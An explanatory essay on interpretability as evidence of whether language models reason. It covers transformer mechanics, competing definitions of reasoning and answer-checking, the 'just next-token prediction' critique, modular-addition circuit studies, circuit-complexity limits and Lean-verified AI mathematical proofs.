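# Interpretability as a test of whether language models reason

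## What it means for a language model to reason and to check an answer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers have used its methods on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to investigate the disputed question of whether these models reason. A model's answers alone rarely settle the question, because a model that multiplies two numbers and a model that produces a likely-looking number can give the same answer. The difference matters most when a model checks an answer. A check based on how plausible the answer looks will miss errors that look right, which are also the ones a human reader is most likely to miss.

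### From text to the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or parts of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the most probable token after "To be or not to" might be "be". To produce longer text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

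The dominant design for such models is the transformer. For example, gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Stronger open models have appeared since, but gpt-oss-120b is easier to explain. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models.

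Its computation begins by replacing each token with a vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. The layers then revise it in the light of the surrounding text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector at each token position the name that has stuck, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

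stream after layer L = initial token vector + all attention outputs up to L + all feed-forward outputs up to L

The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, in which whatever one layer adds persists until a later layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in language models, concludes from this that components have no other way to pass information across layers and positions. Anything a model computes early and uses late in the same pass therefore has to go through the stream, which makes the stream a natural place to look for it.

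Each layer has two parts. One part, the attention heads, moves information between positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", interpreting "it" requires information from the vector at "class", and a head can copy that information to the position of "it". *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the steps. For the token at position i, the head compares its vector with the vector of every token up to and including i. It multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, takes their dot products, and divides by a constant, which gives one score for each of those tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the head multiplies each token's original vector by another learned matrix, weights the result by that token's share, and adds the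 total to the stream at position i. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 64 heads that do this in parallel, for a total of 2,304 heads.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Loftus and colleagues describe its neurons as pattern detectors. A neuron measures how closely the vector matches a pattern in its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion. As a formula, with x for the incoming vector and g for the nonlinear function:

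feed-forward output = sum over neurons u of g(x · inputᵤ) × outputᵤ

Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token. Processing a token therefore uses only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The pass ends when softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

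Some recent models depart from this outline. The Kimi team's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, uses a technique called Attention Residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that this technique replaces the fixed sum with a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and that the model learns the weighting. An analysis that relies on the fixed sum needs adjusting before it applies to such a model.

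### Weights, activations and latent representations

A model's architecture, weights and activations are easy to confuse. The architecture is the number of layers and heads and how they are connected. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model computes for a given input. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with each prompt.

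In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions or solves problems. Two models that share most of their design can behave differently because of post-training. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which the Kimi team reports improved it in every domain.

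Activations are numerous and unlabeled. The smaller model in OpenAI's release, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and the same vector length of 2,880, and it writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Recording the residual stream once per layer for one such problem would give about 1.4 billion numbers. Some pattern among them may carry the value of an intermediate sum or separate true statements from false ones. Such a pattern is called a latent representation because it is in the activations and need not appear in the text.

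Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers ask for more, and they set out two conditions: the pattern must carry information about the feature, and the model must use that information to produce its output. Their example is grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", not "is". If a separately trained classifier can predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, the information is decodable. If removing the information makes the model produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, it is causally used. Millière and Buckner add that a representation in the full sense must also be capable of being wrong, which requires a theory of what the pattern is *for*. The first two conditions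 are enough for most experiments, but much confusion comes from citing research that tested only one of them as evidence for both.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write a chain of thought, which is the text between the question and the final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the practice to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. The training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result, such as a correct final answer.

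Longer chains of thought are associated with higher scores. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning-effort settings, and higher settings produce more text. On the 2025 AIME, without tools such as a calculator, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

The architecture partly explains why writing out intermediate steps helps a model. A single pass through gpt-oss-120b ends after 36 layers, however hard the problem is. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a number written in one step is available to the next. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems with many sequential steps that no single pass could handle. The AIME scores show that the extra text helps, but not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer. A great deal of computation happens in the activations whether or not the model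 writes anything.

### Two senses of "reasoning"

There is no settled definition of reasoning, even though some models are called "reasoning models". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reviewed definitions in the research literature and concluded that the meaning of the word "is not clear at all". The same model can count as reasoning under one definition but not under another. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts intuitive judgement, including its biases, as informal reasoning. By that definition, a model that accepts an answer because it looks plausible is reasoning, though badly. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines reasoning as generating *and verifying* the intermediate steps between prompt and output. Many researchers avoid the question of definition. As *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes, they often evaluate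 reasoning by what a model does, such as whether it can maintain a coherent chain of inference or revise a conclusion given new evidence.

Some philosophical accounts of reasoning are even more demanding. Paul Boghossian's, which Millière and Buckner discuss, requires the reasoner to take the premises as justifying the conclusion. On this account, if language models have no beliefs, they do not reason, and no experiment on activations would change that. The position is coherent, but it leaves little for interpretability to test.

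Two senses of "reasoning" are more useful for reading the evidence. In the broad sense, reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it, as in a proof, a diagnosis or a decision about which train to catch. Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure in a similar way. In the strict sense, reasoning means applying a general procedure reliably, whatever the content. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that people want this reliability from an AI system "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not."

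The strict sense has a counterpart in philosophy. Millière and Buckner borrow Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on their particular content and those that do not. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned something only about those words. But the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A" works for any A and B.

Højer proposes two measures of how reliably a model reasons. The first is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when a text x is rewritten in a way that preserves its logic, such as changing "17 × 6" to "6 × 17". Højer measures this change by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of tokens, and calls the model approximately invariant if the distance stays below a small number ε. The second is whether the model gives y a probability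 of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, wherever a rule of inference leads from x to y. Both measures treat reliability as a matter of degree, which seems right because people aren't perfectly invariant either. They accept an invalid syllogism more readily when its conclusion is believable.

Højer does not think a good score would establish reasoning. In Højer's view, it would show that the model's output is stable, but any logic in that output would be a regularity of the data, because training only pushes a model to match its data. Millière and Buckner reject that last step. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it learned by predicting them. Højer's argument is stronger when applied to the measures themselves, because they are based only on outputs, and a low ε could come from either a general procedure inside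 the model or a large stock of special cases.

A model can reason in the broad sense without meeting the strict standard. Suppose that, to multiply 17 by 6, it writes that 10 × 6 is 60, that 7 × 6 is 42, and that the total is 102. If those steps led to the answer, the model reasoned in the broad sense. If the same model goes wrong on seven-digit numbers, it has not met the strict standard. A pocket calculator meets that standard for multiplication, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons.

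### Checking an answer

Now put a proposed answer in front of a model and ask whether it is right. The working definition of *analytic verification* below is not a standard one from the literature. A check counts as analytic verification if it meets four conditions:

1. The model derives the result independently of the proposed answer.
2. It compares the two.
3. Its verdict depends on that comparison.
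4. The verdict stays right when surface cues mislead.

Partial checks of an answer can miss errors that the full derivation would catch. For example, the claim that 17 × 6 = 112 is wrong, since the product is 102, but 112 has the right number of digits and only one of them is wrong. Anyone who multiplies 7 by 6, writes down the 2 and carries a 5 instead of a 4 will get 112. Someone judging by plausibility may well accept it. Checking the last digit doesn't reveal the error, because 7 × 6 also ends in 2. Estimating the size doesn't either, because the product must lie between 15 × 6 = 90 and 20 × 6 = 120, and 112 does. A test for multiples of 3 happens to catch this error, because any multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3 and 112 is not, but the wrong answers 108 and 132 would pass the same test.

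| Check | 102 (correct) | 112 | 132 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit is 2 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Lies between 90 and 120 | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Is a multiple of 3 | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Derive 102 and compare | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A model that combined all three shortcuts would judge every proposed answer to this problem correctly without computing the product, because 102 is the only multiple of 3 between 90 and 120 that ends in 2. Testing the model on larger numbers would reveal the shortcuts. For example, 4,817 × 6 is 28,902, but the model would also accept 28,812, which ends in 2, is a multiple of 3, and lies between 4,800 × 6 and 4,900 × 6.

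Memory raises a similar difficulty. A product as small as 17 × 6 may well occur in the training text, so a model might recall 102 and compare it with 112. The model would really be comparing the numbers, and its verdict might depend on the comparison, but it would not have worked out 102. Reasoning can include some recall, since people who multiply on paper also know 7 × 6 by heart, but the procedure must still work for products that the model has never seen.

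The first condition also excludes a model that sees the proposed answer, 112, and produces steps that lead to it, like a student who has looked up the answer at the back of the book. One test is to vary the proposed answer and see whether the derived value stays at 102. A model could also compute 102, carry it in its activations, and still print "correct" because the equation looks familiar, which is why the second and third conditions matter. If the verdict depends on the comparison, changing the 102 inside the model to 112 should turn a rejection into an acceptance. Only the fourth condition can be tested directly from outside, with wrong answers that look right and right answers that look odd. The other three concern what happens inside the model. A model that substitutes plausibility for verification, as language models do according to one argument, could fail all three and still give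 the right verdict on most everyday questions.

It also matters where the standard of correctness comes from. Sometimes the prompt states it. In the puzzle CountDown, the solver has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model on this task. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries combinations in its chain of thought, marks each failure as "not 28", and stops at 40 × 14 / 20. To judge an attempt, it has to evaluate the expression and compare the result with the target in the prompt, where an attention head can attend to it. Lee and colleagues chose the task partly for that reason, and they say that most reasoning tasks have no such target.

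The prompt "17 × 6 = 112" contains the factors and the proposed answer but not the correct one, so the standard for checking it has to come from general knowledge, here of how to multiply. A claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is harder still to check, because no rule gives the capital. The nearest thing to analytic verification would be to recall Canberra without being led by the sentence and then compare. The false sentence is also plausible, because Sydney and Australia appear together so often. Experiments on answer-checking cover both standards found in the prompt and standards drawn from general knowledge, and a result about one kind does not automatically apply to the other. For example, an attention head that can find the correct answer 28 in one prompt cannot find 102 in "17 × 6 = 112", because it isn't there.

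## What a known architecture and open weights tell us, and what they leave unknown

Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and reproduce every step of its arithmetic. Some critics think the basic design shows that such a model cannot reason, since all it does is predict tokens. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue for this view in detail in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. If they are right, no language model performs analytic verification, because it has no internal mechanism for testing a claim.

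### The argument from next-token prediction

Their argument has five steps:

1. A language model estimates how likely each token is to come next, and it learned to do so from statistical regularities in human writing.
2. Generating text is therefore a random walk on a graph. The nodes are tokens, the context sets the probability of moving from one to another, and the program samples a move.
3. Nothing in this procedure refers to truth. Sampling settings change how often the program picks unlikely tokens, but they add no test of correctness. True and false continuations come from the same distribution.
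4. More data and more weights improve the estimates without changing the kind of process.
5. So a model cannot verify a claim. When its answer is right, the likely text happened to agree with the facts.

The argument does not depend on models making mistakes, so higher test scores would not refute it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation, and they hold that it persists even when every output is accurate. They list seven differences from human judgment, including what they see as models' lack of causal reasoning and of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own uncertainty and errors. On their account, a model that writes "I'm not sure" has produced a likely phrase without reporting an internal signal. Their argument rests mainly on the architecture, though they cite some behavioral evidence, such as a drop in performance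 on hypothetical causal relationships. Quattrociocchi has also worked on an experiment about news credibility.

The argument is weak because it treats a description of the sampling procedure as a description of the whole model. The random walk describes what happens after the model has computed its probabilities, not how it computes them. Suppose a model is given "17 × 6 = 112. This equation is" and assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.98. It may have derived 102 and compared it with 112, or it may have responded to something about how the equation looks. Both processes fit the description of a random walk on a graph, and so does a pocket calculator, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. But in the first case, the model treats true and false equations differently because it has checked the arithmetic.

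This is the redescription fallacy again. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The description is correct, but the conclusion also needs the premise that hammers and strings cannot produce harmony. Likewise, the argument about language models would be valid if someone showed that no next-token predictor could carry out a check.

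Millière and Buckner's null hypothesis is that a language model resembles Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead converses like an adult human by looking up replies that its programmers stored in advance. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorize random labels for millions of examples. Refuting it takes evidence about what happens inside a trained model.

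Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this style of argument "Justaism", after phrases such as "it's just a next-token predictor". They reply that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". A simple training objective can produce a complicated system. They grant that the analogy is imperfect, since the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than online text. They add that most current models also go through reinforcement learning, sometimes with rewards for objectively correct results. This weakens the claim that nothing in a model's development refers to truth, although rewarding right answers can reinforce shortcuts that happen to produce them as well as real checking.

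The label only partly fits Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Hussain and colleagues apply it to critics who never say which capacity is missing, and they exempt substantive theoretical arguments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues name the capacities they think are missing, but they don't show that a trained transformer lacks them.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, locates the error with a framework from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. Marr proposed that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels:

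| Level | Question | Pocket calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Multiplying numbers | Predicting the next token |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and procedures does it use? | Shifting and adding digits | Largely unknown |
| Implementation | What carries out the procedure? | Transistors | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

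"It predicts the next token" describes a model at the computational level. Whether the model multiplies two numbers or judges how plausible a product looks is a question at the algorithmic level. Kelly compares confusing the two levels to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's particular course. Kelly still shares some of the critics' worries, and thinks that training preserves the patterns of human reasoning but loses the links between particular claims and their evidence.

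### The same task, learned in different ways

Some networks are small enough for researchers to find the algorithm they have learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

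Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained to add numbers had learned to do so using trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. The researchers discovered this method by applying Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, to the network's weights and activations.

The clock face shows how this works. Put each number n at an angle of 30° × n, and write w for the step of 30°. To add a = 10 and b = 5, the network starts from the cosine and sine of 300° and of 150°. It combines them with two school identities:

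cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The identities give 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°, the position of the number 3. The network then scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

For c = 3 the angle is 30° × 12 = 360°, a full turn, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. But c = 4 gets 0.87, so a small disturbance could tip the result. The network solves this by doing the calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. In the clock example, a second frequency with steps of 150° separates the candidates much better:

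| Candidate c | a + b − c | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores a full point below the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

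They tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosine terms. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores and gave a lower error on unseen pairs than the network.

The history of training matters as much as the final algorithm. The network first memorized its training pairs. The trigonometric mechanism then formed gradually alongside the memorized answers, which the network finally lost because the training procedure penalized large weights. Accuracy rose suddenly during this last stage, after the mechanism was already in place. The network went from recalling answers to computing them, even though its architecture and task stayed the same and it answered every training pair correctly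 both early in training and at the end.

Architecture and task may leave even more open than that. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two methods. They called the one that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. A network with standard attention learned it, while a network whose attention could not vary with the input learned another method, the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle, which usually gives a point inside it, and then works out which slice the average falls in. Its score has an extra factor:

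score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 both give 3. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is cos 15°, or 0.97, for 8 and 7, but cos 75°, or 0.26, for 10 and 5, so the same correct answer gets a much lower score from the second pair. The factor is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average lies at the center of the circle and belongs to no slice. A network can compensate by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

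McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from several remainders. For example, 10 + 5 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates, and the correct answer lies where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues still allow that the details can differ greatly between networks.

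For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They compared groups of neurons sharing a frequency. In both networks, these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

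This also casts doubt on part of the account by Nanda and colleagues. Researchers agree on the circles, the frequencies and the cosine scores, but disagree about how a network combines its two inputs and how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. The Clock and the Pizza are therefore a questionable example of one task with two solutions, and the change from memorizing to computing within a single network is a better one.

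### Why the weights are hard to read

Everyone in this dispute had the complete weights of very small networks, but they still had to find the mathematical description that would make those weights intelligible. For example, researchers used the Fourier transform suited to addition to analyze networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime. They found a dense mixture of frequencies, and the algorithm looked much less orderly than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transform suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder of 12 divided by 7.

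Language models are harder still, partly because they represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Kelly describes concepts as overlapping directions in the activations, an arrangement called superposition. In a toy case with two neurons and three concepts, the concepts' directions lie 120° apart in a plane. Measuring the activation along one direction also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two concepts. Each neuron helps represent several concepts, so no single weight or neuron has a meaning by itself.

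Nonlinear functions cause another difficulty at every layer of a deep model. One common function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron receives 3 from one component and −2 from another, it outputs 1. If each component acted alone, the outputs would be 3 and 0, which add up to 3. An analyst therefore cannot study the components one at a time and then add up their effects.

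The effective computation also changes with the input. Attention shares vary from text to text, as does the choice of experts in gpt-oss-120b. A weight that matters for an arithmetic problem may have no effect on the answer to a geography question.

Researchers can remove the nonlinearity altogether for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that many open models consist of operations of the form A(x) × x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs a prompt, freezes every A(x) at its value in that run, and derives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden did this for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, including one with 14 billion weights.

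The method is exact for that prompt and fails for any other. For example, x² can be written as 3 × x when x = 3, which correctly gives 9, but at x = 4 this frozen version gives 12 instead of 16. Writing "3 × x" also hides that the 3 came from x. Similarly, the frozen matrices include the results of the model's attention shares and other choices, but not how the model computed them. If a model rejects "17 × 6 = 112", an equivalent linear system will reproduce the rejection whether the model calculated 102 or reacted to how the equation looks.

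The size of the matrices is also a problem. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so a prompt of eight tokens yields about 75 million numbers. Golden does extract some readable structure from them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the dominant directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge", and to possible continuations, such as "most" and "first". These are clues about which words influence the output, but they don't provide a procedure that one could apply to the next prompt.

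Complete data about a system can be far from an explanation of it, as a study of an ordinary computer chip shows. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor from an early Atari game console, as if it were a brain. Jonas and Kording had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of each one at every moment. Engineers already understand this chip at all of Marr's levels. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers and saves the result. Jonas and Kording tested whether the neuroscience methods would recover this description.

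The methods did not recover it. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call any of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

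Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment might have worked better if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. The modular-addition studies had that advantage because their networks performed only one operation. A language model is more like the chip running games, except that nobody designed the model's internal procedures, so analysts have no engineer's account to compare with their own.

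### What one forward pass can compute

The architecture sets some limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. The pass goes through a fixed number of layers however long the prompt is, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that a circuit of fixed depth can simulate it. Anything such circuits can't compute is therefore also beyond a single pass.

The relevant circuits belong to a class called TC⁰. A circuit in this class has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and its number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, it can use threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰. If the precision of the model's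 numbers stays constant as the input grows, the limit tightens to AC⁰, the same class without threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

Using membership of TC⁰ to show that transformers cannot do a particular task usually requires an unproved assumption. One such task is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions to swap pairs of them. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may become slightly deeper as the input grows. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a similar argument about deciding whether two points in a network are connected. That argument only needs the assumption that TC⁰ does not contain L, the class of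 problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. Since NC¹ lies inside L, a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would establish both limits.

Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but the question appears to be still open in December 2026. Its status needs checking because AI systems have begun to settle old problems in the field. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses the November 2026 proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Those proofs do not decide whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, and the limits on transformers do not depend on P ≠ NP. Few limits on transformers have been proved without assuming that complexity classes differ. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) counts only one for transformers with several layers, which Chen and colleagues proved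 in 2025 for decoder-only models, the type that chatbots use.

These limits don't rule out analytic verification. Multiplying two whole numbers and comparing two numbers are both in TC⁰, so a fixed-depth transformer could in principle take "17 × 6 = 112", compute 102, compare it with 112 and reject the equation, all in one pass. The critics' argument would hold only if a next-token predictor couldn't do such a check, which is false for this kind of problem. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't show that a 36-layer model will fail on any particular short puzzle.

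Writing intermediate tokens relaxes these limits. A model can solve the cup problem by writing down the new order after each swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest order, and the number of passes grows with the number of swaps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends this idea to any computation by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer's tokens record what the machine writes and how it moves along the tape. To read the symbol at the current position, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that recorded a symbol being written there. Simulating t steps takes a number of tokens roughly proportional to t, plus the length of the input.

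The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within L. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can solve every problem that requires tracking a fixed set of possible states, including the cups. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that with a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

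These positive results show that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that the results do not show that training will find those weights. A model with room for a long calculation may still have learned to write text that only resembles one.

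## What right and wrong answers show about the process behind them

Theory shows that a transformer could check a calculation, but not that any trained model does. A trained model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect about it. By December 2026, AI models had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while leading models still failed some questions that most people answer in about a minute. Each of these facts rules out some accounts of how models work but is compatible with several others.

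### Proofs of open problems

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August, software was doing much of the checking. OpenAI released ten results by an early version of its Astra model, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. According to Quartz (2026), every result came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

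Larger results followed. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a $1 million prize, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

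These results refute the hypothesis that a model, like Blockhead, only looks up stored replies. Nobody had published these proofs, so a model could not have copied them from a textbook. Whether it could have copied the Navier–Stokes proof from elsewhere is disputed. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model did not look up user data. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. Most of OpenAI's October results are better evidence, because they came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

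A weaker version of the recall hypothesis remains possible. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model combines familiar kinds of steps into a plausible whole. Human mathematicians reuse familiar steps too, so the view does not obviously conflict with the proofs. Distinguishing reasoning from retrieval requires knowing whether a model keeps a step because it follows from the previous ones or because it resembles steps that usually do.

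### Checking by the model and checking by Lean

A model can write a flawless proof even if it checks nothing. Suppose each step it writes has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. A 1,000-step proof then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of containing no mistakes, or about 1 in 23,000. But if Lean tests every step and the model retries each rejected one, the same model will finish after about 1,010 attempts. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, contrasts Lean's test with asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. In a system like this, Lean does the analytic verification. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, so its successes show little about the model's own checking.

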